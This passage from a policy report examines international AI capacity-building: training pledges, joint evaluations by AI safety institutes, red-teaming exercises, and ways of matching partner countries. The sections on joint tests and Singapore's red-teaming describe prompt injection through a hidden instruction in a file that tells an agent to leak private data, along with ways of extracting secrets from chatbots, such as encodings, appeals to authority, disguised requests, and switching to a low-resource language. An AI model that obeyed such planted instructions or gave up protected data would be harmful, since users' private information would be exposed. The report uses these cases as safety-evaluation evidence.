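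The ministry's description of the plan names no African government and sets no obligation for the universities. But Japan comes closer than China to the fourth quantity, because it intends to connect graduates with local and Japanese companies for joint research, pilot projects and new businesses. Contracts with these companies would give graduates a reason to keep using what they learned. If Japan added a target, such as 2,000 graduates in AI jobs in Africa by August 2028, when the three years end, outsiders could judge whether the training led to jobs as well as how many people attended.

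### British and Canadian money for institutions

Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre jointly run the AI for Development programme, which mostly supports research institutions and projects. The United Nations lists it among the capacity-building efforts that governments and development banks already fund.

Some of this work overlaps with FAIR Forward, a German programme that ran from 2019 to 2026 with Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. The British ministry and the Canadian centre were among its partners, according to *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026). Germany's help drafting Ghana's national AI strategy brought in the British ministry, which strengthened the strategy's review and adoption. A laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology then took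 on the job of coordinating government, academia and donors.

A laboratory employs its researchers, so those who train there already have jobs in the country. The receiver's contribution is also easier to identify, since a university can commit to providing salaries, rooms and teaching hours. But a few strong institutions in a few countries get most of the benefit, and a tier 0 country with no laboratory to support may get none. The most informative measure of this funding would be the number of researchers the institution still employs after the grant ends.

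### What Germany counted

FAIR Forward has published more about its trainees than most programmes, which makes it easier to see how the four quantities differ. Dubey and colleagues put the number of professionals trained at more than 256,400. Of these, 254,127, or over 99%, were learners on 53 online courses. Dubey and colleagues write that these learners "have benefited", which could mean anything from opening the first lesson to finishing the course. The programme's own results matrix gives a figure of 16,000 for a stricter measure, people who "successfully completed" a course on responsible AI.

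FAIR Forward also ran a much smaller programme, a bootcamp in AI and data science for women and minoritised groups, which it piloted in South Africa and extended to Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda. The bootcamp taught Python programming, statistics, machine learning and ethics, and offered childcare and a timetable that fitted around paid work. Nearly 8,000 people applied for 180 seats. Participants make up less than 0.1% of the people FAIR Forward trained, but graduates are far more likely than the average online learner to be able to do AI work.

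*New skill unlocked*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), reports that the organisers also followed up with the 180 graduates, and 65% completed a survey and gave interviews on what the training had done for them. That is a good response rate, but it leaves out 63 people. If 80% of those who answered were using their new skills at work, the true share among all 180 could be anywhere from 52% to 87%, depending on how many of the other 63 were doing so. People who did well are probably more willing to reply, so the lower half of the range is more likely.

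Even a perfect survey wouldn't show how much the course added, because with 44 applicants for each seat, the organisers could choose people who would have done well without it. They could have measured the course's effect at little expense by drawing lots among equally qualified applicants and, a year later, comparing those who got seats with those who didn't. Any heavily oversubscribed course could do the same, and the people who lost the draw would be no worse off than if they had been rejected another way.

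### The 87 per cent

One statistic does seem to measure lasting results. In its July 2025 report on financing AI capacity, the United Nations describes a German five-module course for officials and says that "Over 87 per cent of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The report presents this as showing that technical help works without money, but it cites no source and doesn't say when the course took place or how many people graduated.

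The description fits a FAIR Forward course from late 2021. *Handbook for Implementing a Capacity Building Programme for Policy Makers on AI* (Adams, Aneja and colleagues, 2022) describes how South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council ran it online for officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana. Each module had two four-hour days and then a debriefing on an assignment. Participants worked in country groups of about five, which implies about 30 people in all. Senior managers released their staff for the sessions, and the officials' own presentations made up about half of the course, so the receivers contributed more than the UN's account suggests.

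The organisers surveyed participants before the course, after the second module and after the course ended. They asked about satisfaction, teaching quality, technical problems and whether the modules had equipped people to develop AI policy. None of the three surveys covered whether anyone had implemented a strategy, and the last went out about a week after the closing ceremony, too early to measure outcomes at 18 months. If the 87% comes from this course, someone must have collected that figure later.

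The 87% figure is also hard to reconcile with the makeup of the groups. Officials in Telangana work for a state government, so they could not have implemented a national strategy. If the six groups were about equal in size, the other five made up roughly 83% of the participants, so the total would fall short of 87% even if all of them had succeeded. Counting countries instead of people doesn't help, because no whole number of countries out of six comes to 87%.

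The timing rules out the claim more firmly. Eighteen months from the end of the course was about June 2023. *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) covered the same places, plus Indonesia and the rest of India. Anthony, Govender and colleagues noted that the countries had not started implementing their AI policies as of June 2024, a year later. FAIR Forward helped publish both the course handbook and the playbook, so it had no obvious reason to understate its own success.

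The UN may have meant a different course. FAIR Forward trained policymakers in all its partner countries, put a self-paced version of the 2021 course online, and ran a three-month programme for 23 Indonesian officials. But such a figure would be hard to interpret for any of these courses, because governments, rather than individual graduates, implement strategies. Five graduates from one ministry would count as five successes for a single strategy. "Implemented" may also have replaced a weaker phrase, such as "contributed to".

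Even if the figure were correct, with every graduate traced and every strategy in force, it would show only that most graduates came from countries that put strategies into effect soon afterwards, not that the course was the reason. Governments that are already writing a strategy are the most likely to send people on a course about it. When the organisers asked in the first module what was unique about AI in participants' countries, one participant replied "we are finalising with AI policy". FAIR Forward also gave Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda direct help with their strategies, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the course from the effect of that help.

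There is better evidence of a more modest result, that the course led to contacts that outlasted it by almost three years. About 20 officials from the six places founded the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network in Cape Town in March 2022, a few months after the course, and Indonesia joined later. The network was still meeting in October 2024, when 22 policymakers from seven countries gathered in Kenya, according to BMZ's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*. A photo caption on the same page seems to include outside experts and FAIR Forward staff in the 22. It isn't clear how many of the people in Kenya had taken the course, which matters because officials change jobs.

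### If 70 of 100 leave

Suppose a holder promises to train 100 engineers from a poorer country. All 100 finish the course and pass a demanding test, but within a year 70 have emigrated to better-paid jobs, some of them in the holder's own companies.

The holder has kept its promise if it promised places, attendance or ability, but it has fallen far short if it promised 100 engineers at work in the receiving country. It would be odd to blame the holder alone, since it doesn't control salaries in the receiver's universities, or to blame the receiver, which promised nothing. Under the pledge as written, neither government has broken its word, even though the receiving country has 30 engineers instead of 100.

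Emigration is a bigger risk after advanced training than after a six-day workshop, which won't get anyone a visa. The people most likely to leave are those who learned the most, such as Japan's 500 core professionals, so judging programmes by how many graduates stay would tempt a holder to teach them less. Emigration can also benefit the home country. Emigrants send money home and may return with experience, and the prospect of a job abroad probably leads more people to study AI. The United Nations suggests involving experts who live abroad in training at home and offering graduates of local courses incentives to stay. Still, a ministry that needs someone to test a diagnostic system next month gains little from an engineer who has moved abroad.

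Funded posts would make the most difference. If the receiver commits to creating 60 posts at a stated salary, an outsider can tell who failed when graduates leave. If the posts were never created, the receiver has broken its commitment. If graduates leave even though the posts exist, the salary was probably too low, and the parties know what to change.

The holder could pay for some of this if the receiver can't. Say training costs $20,000 a person. The 100 engineers then cost $2 million, or about $67,000 for each of the 30 who stay. If a $10,000 supplement for the first year at home raised that number to 60, the total would be $2.6 million, or about $43,000 for each engineer who stayed. In general, let *t* be the cost of training one person, *s* the supplement, *r*₀ the share who stay without it and *r*₁ the share who stay with it. The supplement lowers the cost of each engineer who stays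 if

*s* < *t* (1/*r*₀ − 1/*r*₁),

which here means anything under about $33,000. The calculation charges the programme for all 60, including the 30 who would have stayed without the money. It doesn't cover what happens when the supplement ends.

Under a return fellowship, the holder must pay graduates who trained abroad to work in their home country for a fixed time. This suits a poor receiver because it needs no new line in the receiver's budget. However, graduates may leave when the payments end. If the parties count them in the twelfth month of a one-year fellowship, nearly all will still be there, so the count should take place at least six months after the last payment.

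Teaching colleagues at home helps the country keep trained people even if the original trainees leave. If each of the 100 brings two colleagues up to the same standard before leaving, the country has 200 trained people besides the 30 who stay, minus any colleagues who also move abroad. The 2021 German course included a mild version of this idea, aiming to equip "multipliers" in each country who would pass on what they learned. The standard is likely to slip from one generation of trainees to the next, so the colleagues should take the same test.

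Some governments would prefer to place the obligation on graduates, by requiring them to repay a bond if they leave early. This can be fair when the sum is modest and people know about it before they enrol. But a bond is hard to collect from abroad, and a harsher version would conflict with the right to leave one's own country, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises. Placing the obligations on the two governments avoids these problems.

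With such terms, the pledge might have the holder train 100 engineers by December 2027 and pay return fellowships for a year, while the receiver creates 60 permanent posts and gives each engineer four hours a week to teach. An independent examiner would test the engineers and their pupils, then count how many were working in the country in mid-2029. If fewer than 50 were, both governments would raise the salary and then pay for a second intake. The terms would therefore set out what each government owed if, for example, 70 of the 100 engineers left.

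## Evaluation support: helping another country test AI systems

Testing an AI system takes trained people and several things that training cannot provide. Suppose a health ministry is about to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Kiswahili and wants to know whether the chatbot's advice is safe.

### What a test needs

The ministry's testers need access to the model. They can download an open model, but they can reach a closed one only through the developer's service, whose terms may forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards. They also need a test set, a list of questions or tasks in the language patients will use, with a rule for what counts as a good answer. Finally, they need software to send each task to the model and record the reply, compute to run the model, and someone to judge the replies.

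| A test needs | What a holder can lend | What the receiver still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its contacts with developers, if they agree | The legal power to test what its own agencies buy |
| A test set | Tasks in English, with a scoring rule | Translations, and tasks based on local law, medicine and crime |
| Software | A free testing program and help with setting it up | An engineer to keep it running |
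| Compute | A modest cloud account | Very little |
| Judges | A labelling guide and training in how to use it | Fluent speakers who know the subject |

Compute is scarce elsewhere, but it is the easy part of evaluation support. In a 2025 joint test, nine members of an international network gave two models 156 tasks in nine languages, for a total of about 2,800 runs. An ordinary cloud account could probably handle that. Judging the runs took more work, because a person had to read each one, label it a pass or a fail, and rate the output on four other points. At ten minutes per run (a guess), a fluent speaker would have needed 52 hours to judge the 312 runs in one language.

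A ministry with little money can also test less. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, that testers should first settle which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They should then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those reveal something. For the health ministry, the decision is whether to buy the chatbot.

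### From pairs of institutes to a network

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum in which they planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and agreed to explore staff exchanges. Britain and Canada made a similar agreement the following month. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had let them examine before release.

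These exchanges were between holders. A tier 0 country couldn't have joined on the same terms, because it had no institute to exchange staff with and developers were unlikely to offer it early access. Later pairs have also involved well-equipped countries. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents can complete routine work without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

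The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, opened this work to a wider group. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none is from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The new name drops the word "safety" and emphasizes measurement. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting. CAISI (2026) said afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network,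 a reminder that countries with AI capacity join for their own reasons.

Countries outside the network can use some of what it produces. The network's first guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is meant for independent evaluators and for the governments and businesses that need them, in member countries or elsewhere. According to UK AISI, it covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug a test. Countries with AI capacity need no extra resources to share it with another country. But it helps most where some skills already exist, because a ministry without an engineer can do little with a guide on debugging.

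### What the joint tests found about testers

The network has run three rounds of joint tests, mainly to improve the methods that institutes use to test models.

Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its opening meeting in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. The testers examined the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages, and learned that small differences in method could change a score.

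Singapore, Japan and Britain led a testing round on languages and published the results in February 2025 in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The list did not include the United States, which had helped lead the pilot and was also absent from the next round. Testers put harmful requests to two open models in ten languages and compared an AI judge's assessments with those of human reviewers. The models' safeguards and the judge's reliability both varied by language.

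The 2025 round on agents is the best documented. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands: Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of only three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

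The fraud and leakage strand covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore used its testing software, Moonshot, to run two models as agents, a large closed one and a smaller open one. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing. Other tasks were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but carelessly worded, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent failed if it refused an innocent task.

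The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the open model 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent that couldn't work the tools also failed the carelessly worded tasks, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in this kind of breakdown. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way, even if every label is right.

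The testers didn't agree on every label, and some may have been wrong. Two other AI models also judged each run. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Automated judging saves the most labour, but it works least well in languages for which trained reviewers are probably hardest to find.

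Human reviewers also differed in their judgments. Some forced every run into pass or fail, while others more readily marked runs impossible to assess. They disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, a question a health ministry would need to settle. When one country's reviewers label Korean and another's label Kiswahili, a gap between the two languages' scores may come from the reviewers, the translation or the model. Seah and colleagues therefore treat their scores as rough signals and put more weight on what went wrong in the testing.

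### What Kenya gave and got

Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, about 6% of the strand's 156, and the tools for them. The tasks covered crimes such as phishing and impersonation. They were the only set that a participant built for the strand, and almost all the other tasks came from public test sets. Participants also translated all 156 tasks and 132 tools into each language and labelled the results for the languages they covered, which for Kenya meant Kiswahili.

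In return, Kenya got labelled results for two models in Kiswahili, a labelling guide with built-in calculators, and practice in a method that most governments haven't tried. Its representatives also had a say in how the network defines a safe answer. None of this funds staff or provides equipment in Nairobi. Singapore ran the software and led the analysis, so Kenya had less practice at those tasks. France and South Korea ran variations of the test themselves, France on a model that it hosted. They had the staff and equipment to learn more from the exercise.

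Kenya's share of the test can be put to the seven questions that show whether an outsider could tell if a commitment was kept.

| Question | Kenya's part in the 2025 agent test |
|---|---|
| Who? | Singapore's institute and Kenya's representatives, with seven other participants |
| How much? | 156 tasks and 132 tools in Kiswahili, on two models; ten new tasks from Kenya |
| By when? | In time for the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver; full report in January 2026 |
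| Paid from what? | No stated budget; each institute seems to have paid its own people |
| In return for what? | Test runs, guides and analysis for language work, with no stated link between them |
| Checked by whom? | The other participants, and anyone who reads the published methods |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing stated |

The quantities are unusually clear, but they describe work already done. Before the test, no public document showed Kenyan officials what Singapore owed. If Singapore had dropped Kiswahili for lack of time, Kenya would have had no grounds to complain. A one-page plan published beforehand could set the languages, the number of tasks and the date each team would receive its results. It would also make it harder to give a good answer about who should check the labels. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels, but few people in the other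 institutes could have done the same for Kiswahili, though a university in Tanzania could.

### Singapore's red-teaming exercises

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has twice invited people from across Asia, including from countries with no AI safety institute, to do it together.

In the November 2024 exercise, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, came to Singapore to test four models for cultural stereotypes. Another 308 people joined an online round in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 successful attempts from the first event, 69% of them in regional languages. IMDA cautions that that share partly reflects which language the testers knew best. Before the testing, each country's experts chose the biases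 that mattered most at home. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among IMDA's standard categories.

More than 80 people from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, took part in the second exercise in January 2026. The 14 included all ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) other than Timor-Leste, which had joined three months earlier. A local institute in each country nominated testers, who received hands-on training and then had three hours to extract secret codes from seven simulated apps in English and in a language of their own. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

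| How the tester attacked | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose intent the app misses | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual characters or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to authority, manners or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that apps were on average more vulnerable in regional languages across most kinds of attack. This holds for three of the four kinds, but one of those gaps is a single point and only the gap for unusual characters is very large. Apps were more vulnerable in English to appeals to authority or custom. The gaps also depend on the testers, who chose their own attacks and had different levels of skill in each language.

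One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of an app in English, but got it at once in Khmer by asking whether it knew any special words, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). If the English attempt came first, practice may explain some of the difference. Vietnamese testers solved the easy challenges within half an hour, but didn't get comparable results when they tried the same approach, still in Vietnamese, on apps that worked in Malay and other languages. A country therefore can't assume that a neighbour's test covers its own language.

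Real products have the same weakness. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank tested a staff-benefits chatbot through a Singaporean scheme in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of Thai and English. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that, when asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that could pass for investment advice. The test let the bank fix a fault that an English test might have missed. Of the support described here, this comes closest to what the health ministry wants, because the bank tested the system it meant to use.

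### The ASEAN network

Southeast Asia may get a standing body for this work. On 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to establish an AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). They left ministers to work out how to run and fund it, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* from CADE, a project that follows digital policy. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that capacity building would be among its tasks, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

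In July, ASEAN's secretary-general told the Shanghai meeting that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The network has a date, a host and a purpose, which puts it ahead of most declarations, but by then it had no published budget or programme of tests. Singapore's two exercises had already produced data from most of the same countries without a regional declaration.

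Japan has since offered to help. On 17 November 2026 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to the Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). In the reported remarks, she committed no tests, money or staff to it. Japan's institute would be a natural partner for testing, since it co-led the network's round on languages and sent testers to Singapore in January.

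### Can local knowledge pay for support?

A poor receiver may have knowledge of local languages that a rich holder badly wants. Developers sell their models everywhere, and safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in Khmer. Automated judges are weakest in the languages where developers would most like to use them instead of hiring people. IMDA concedes that no single party can test across all the world's languages and cultures. Kenya's ten fraud tasks are a small example of what a receiver can add, since the people who know how a local scam works tend to be the people it targets.

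Language skills give a receiver less bargaining power than they seem to, though. The agent test covered Hindi, Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran is in the network, because the participating institutes found fluent speakers among their own staff. A holder that needs Kiswahili speakers can likewise hire a Kenyan student in London or turn to Tanzania. It can't as easily get a large group of people who live with a system's mistakes, or permission to test inside a country's clinics and tax offices. A receiver should offer those and not rely on translation alone.

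A test set is also easy to copy. Once the receiver hands over its tasks and labels, the holder has no further need to deliver, so the receiver would do better to release them in parts as support arrives. It also has a scientific reason to withhold some permanently, because a model's score means little if its developers trained it on the published test. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their methods but may withhold sensitive data, partly to prevent this contamination.

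Critics could object that joint tests use receivers' labour without building their institutions. The agent test lends this some support, since Kenya's people translated and labelled while Singapore kept the software running and led the analysis. A receiver could take part in every round for ten years and still be unable to run one itself. Developers also gain, because they learn at no cost where their safeguards fail.

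Some evidence suggests that partners do benefit. Six of the eight foreign institutions that worked with Singapore in 2024 returned in 2026, including Indonesia's national research agency and Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and they probably would not have done so if they had gained nothing. It is less clear whether the same people returned. IMDA reported in 2025 that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar exercise covering more regions and languages beyond Hindi. That would be much better evidence, because designing and running its own test would show that India had learned how to do so.

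India has universities that could start from a published method. Laos or Kenya would probably need the holder to pay for two or three posts at a local institute, let the institute's staff run the software from the first round, and have them lead the second. Those staff would also need other regular work, because each round takes only 52 hours of labelling. The receiver can provide it by requiring AI systems to pass a test in the languages people use before public bodies can buy them. If the rule covered every AI system its health and tax ministries wanted to buy, the team would be busy all year and could test the next Kiswahili chatbot without waiting for a joint exercise.

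## Small groups, brokers and the countries left without a partner

If Laos's health ministry wants a country with AI capacity to pay for two testing posts, it first has to find one. Countries find AI partners in roughly three ways. Two governments can choose each other, as Washington and Abu Dhabi did. A small group can divide the work among its members. Or a broker, a body that isn't the main provider, can collect offers and requests and match them.

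### Choosing, dividing and brokering

Two governments can pair up without outside help, and either can leave if the other fails to deliver. But 10 countries with AI capacity would need 920 separate conversations to sound out each of the 92 countries that the UN counts as vulnerable. Officials therefore tend to start with partners they already have, and can easily overlook countries they have never dealt with. Japan, for example, planned its African training around universities with ties to its development agency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026 had never joined a discussion on AI before.

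A small group of countries can make exchanges that no two of its members could make alone. Suppose one country has spare compute and wants farms where its companies can try out software, a second has speech recognition tools and wants compute, and a third has farms and wants speech recognition tools. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one side wants what the other has. But all three can trade if the first gives compute to the second, the second gives speech tools to the third, and the third lets the first use its farms.

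A three-country ring is harder to enforce than a pair. If the first country stops supplying compute to the second, the second can't withhold anything from the first directly. It can only stop sending speech tools to the third, which did nothing wrong, and hope that the third then closes its farms to the first. Three governments that meet often can avoid this by treating a failure towards one member as a failure towards all, but thirty would find that much harder.

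A broker cuts the 920 conversations to 102, one with each country, and may notice rings that the members would have missed. But it needs money or authority to persuade anyone. EuroHPC, which selected the AI Factories and shared the Antennas' costs, had both. A body with neither can still help by making introductions, but the holder remains free to refuse.

### Italy, India and Kenya

Italy, India and Kenya signed their agreement in New Delhi in February 2026, during the AI summit. According to iAfrica, officials called it the first collaboration of its kind between Europe, Asia and Africa. It provides for 15 "high-impact" uses of AI, giving priority to tools that transcribe speech in African languages. They count towards a goal of about 100 "channels for AI dissemination" in developing countries. A joint working group will guide and monitor the first uses, in line with each country's national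 strategy.

Each government also named a body to take part. Italy chose an AI cluster linked to its industry ministry, India the EkStep/People+AI Foundation, and Kenya its directorate for the digital economy. The reported terms don't specify what each body will contribute, but the countries' strengths suggest a sensible division of work. Italy has the Leonardo supercomputer, which African start-ups already use through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, and the new agreement is part of that hub. India has built very large digital identity and payment systems, and Kenya has the speakers, ministries and users.

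The agreement answers more of the seven questions than the Declaration from the same summit, because it names the parties and gives a number. It sets no deadline, though. The plan is to launch the 15 uses "as early as 2026", so the last could begin in 2029 without breaking the agreement. A trial in one clinic and a service for a million farmers could each count as one use. iAfrica reported no budget, and the governments' own working group checks their progress.

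It is unclear how many of the 15 uses have started. The AI Hub has results of its own, including the seven partnerships it arranged in Bologna in June, but these come from work that Italy and UNDP began before the agreement and are not evidence that the three governments have launched anything together.

At about the same time, Italy gave a firmer date for a different plan. It expected to launch an acceleration programme for African start-ups within two to three months, backed by an initial €50 million venture capital fund. Outsiders could fairly call the programme late if it had not appeared by the summer. The working group could make the 15 uses as easy to check by publishing a list with a responsible country, an intended group of users and a latest start date for each.

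### What powers and money the brokers have

Three bodies, one of them still only a proposal, could help match a wider range of countries that have AI capacity with countries that need it. None has announced a budget for this work.

| | Status in late 2026 | What it can do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN matching mechanism | Proposed in July 2025 | Would match gifts in kind to countries that ask for them | None proposed for the mechanism itself |
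| Global network of AI capacity centres | Launched on 5 July 2026; 27 centres by November | Members share what they choose to share | No announced budget |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 | Promotes cooperation and governance; no announced power over members | No announced budget |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres describes the matching mechanism in his 2025 report on financing. He suggests that companies could provide compute credits or AI courses at cost, or at least below market rates, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Countries would have to ask for the help, and it would have to fit their national AI strategies.

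Both conditions work against the weakest countries. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has hardly any market to offer a cloud company. Most of the least developed countries also had no AI strategy in 2024, so they lacked the document their requests were supposed to follow. The report partly allows for this, since a separate platform for funders could help governments work out and describe their needs. That platform would hold a quarterly forum for donors, list projects that need money and publish an annual report. It would not finance anything itself, and each funder would still make its own decisions.

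The network of centres grew out of the same report, which invited governments to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea at an event during the General Assembly, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. The network opened at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). The Shanghai centre, which represents China in the network, helped plan an interim secretariat and draft the operating rules, and contributed proposals for an "offer sheet". A public sheet listing every centre's spare compute, courses and staff time would be about the most useful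 thing the network could produce, because countries can't request support they don't know exists.

Members are mostly universities, research institutes and civil-society organisations. They pool expertise, computing capacity, data sets, models and training materials, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute that Germany's foreign ministry nominated. HIIG itself contributes research and trains local experts who assess the effects of AI systems. A university can offer this kind of help without a treaty, but it can't commit its government's budget, obtain an export licence or promise trained officials a job in a ministry. Several exchanges in earlier sections depended on such promises.

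In July HIIG described the network as being in an early phase, still setting up its structures and rules. By 23 November it had 27 centres in five regions, according to *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The network could add centres without arranging any exchanges, so the number of requests it received and the share it met would be a better measure of its work.

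To join, a country also needs a centre, and founding a national AI centre is one of the steps Guterres sets for countries trying to leave tier 0. Institutions from Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea and Senegal, all least developed countries, signed the framework in Geneva, but other poor countries may have no institution to send.

The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization are governments, so in principle it could deal with licences, budgets and laws. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The agreement commits it to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and its stated aims are international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and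 fair. The reported aims and principles do not include matching offers to requests. China has not announced who will pay for the organisation, what it may require of members or when the agreement takes effect.

Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023. The 5,000 training places Xi announced the next day are China's own offer, and other members have yet to announce anything similar. If China goes on supplying most of the support, the organisation will work more like a single holder with many receivers than like a broker. That could still help Laos a good deal, but a receiver that fell out with China would risk losing its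 provider and its broker at the same time.

### Why the last choice stays last

Even a broker with perfect information may be unable to find everyone a partner. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley explained why in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), which studied how to match students with colleges and men with women. They called a matching unstable if two parties who are not matched with each other would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Those two have reason to drop their partners and make their own deal. A matching with no such pair is stable.

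Suppose three holders have one place each and four receivers, A, B, C and D, would accept any of them. The holders disagree about which receiver is best, but all rank D last.

| | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Holder 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Holder 2 | B, A, C, D |
| Holder 3 | A, C, B, D |
| Receiver A | 2, 1, 3 |
| Receiver B | 1, 2, 3 |
| Receiver C | 1, 3, 2 |
| Receiver D | 1, 2, 3 |

In Gale and Shapley's procedure, every receiver first applies to its favourite holder. Each holder provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the others. Rejected receivers apply to their next choice, and a holder may drop the applicant it was keeping if a better one applies. The procedure stops when no rejected receiver has a holder left to apply to.

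A applies to holder 2, while B, C and D apply to holder 1, which keeps B and rejects the other two. C then applies to holder 3, which is free. D applies to holder 2, which prefers A, and then to holder 3, which prefers C. The final pairs are holder 1 with B, holder 2 with A and holder 3 with C, and D is left without a partner.

If the holders make the offers instead, holder 1 gets A, holder 2 gets B and holder 3 again gets C. This matching is also stable, and holders 1 and 2 prefer it because each gets its first choice. A and B do better when receivers apply, so they have a reason to care how a broker designs its process. D is left out either way, so the choice between these two processes makes no difference to it.

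Any other stable matching would also leave D out. If holder 1 took D, only two places would remain for A, B and C, so at least one of them would have no partner. That receiver would accept holder 1, and holder 1 prefers it to D, so the two would make their own deal and the matching would be unstable. The same argument applies whichever holder takes D and however the holders rank A, B and C.

A broker could still match D with a holder, but the match would last only while something stopped that holder from switching partners. A signed agreement with a fixed term and a penalty might prevent that.

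With four receivers and three places, persuasion or payment only changes which country misses out. If D offers holder 3 something valuable, such as permission to test systems in its own clinics, and moves above C in that holder's ranking, D gets the place and C goes without. A donor that paid holder 3 to take D would have the same effect. Everyone gets a partner only if there is a fourth place and its holder would rather give it to D than leave it empty. The holder may well prefer to leave it empty if what D offers in return is worth less than the support costs.

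Real holders don't all rank receivers the same way. Some favour neighbours, former colonies or countries that speak their language, and Moldova's place in Europe helped it get an Antenna. But their choices overlap. Kenya, for example, belongs to the international network of testing institutes, was a partner in Germany's FAIR Forward programme, signed the agreement with Italy and India, and has an institution in the Geneva network. Unlike a student, who can attend only one college, a popular receiver can also accept several partners at once, so the last country in line may wait even longer than in the example.

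### The 48 states that funders might miss

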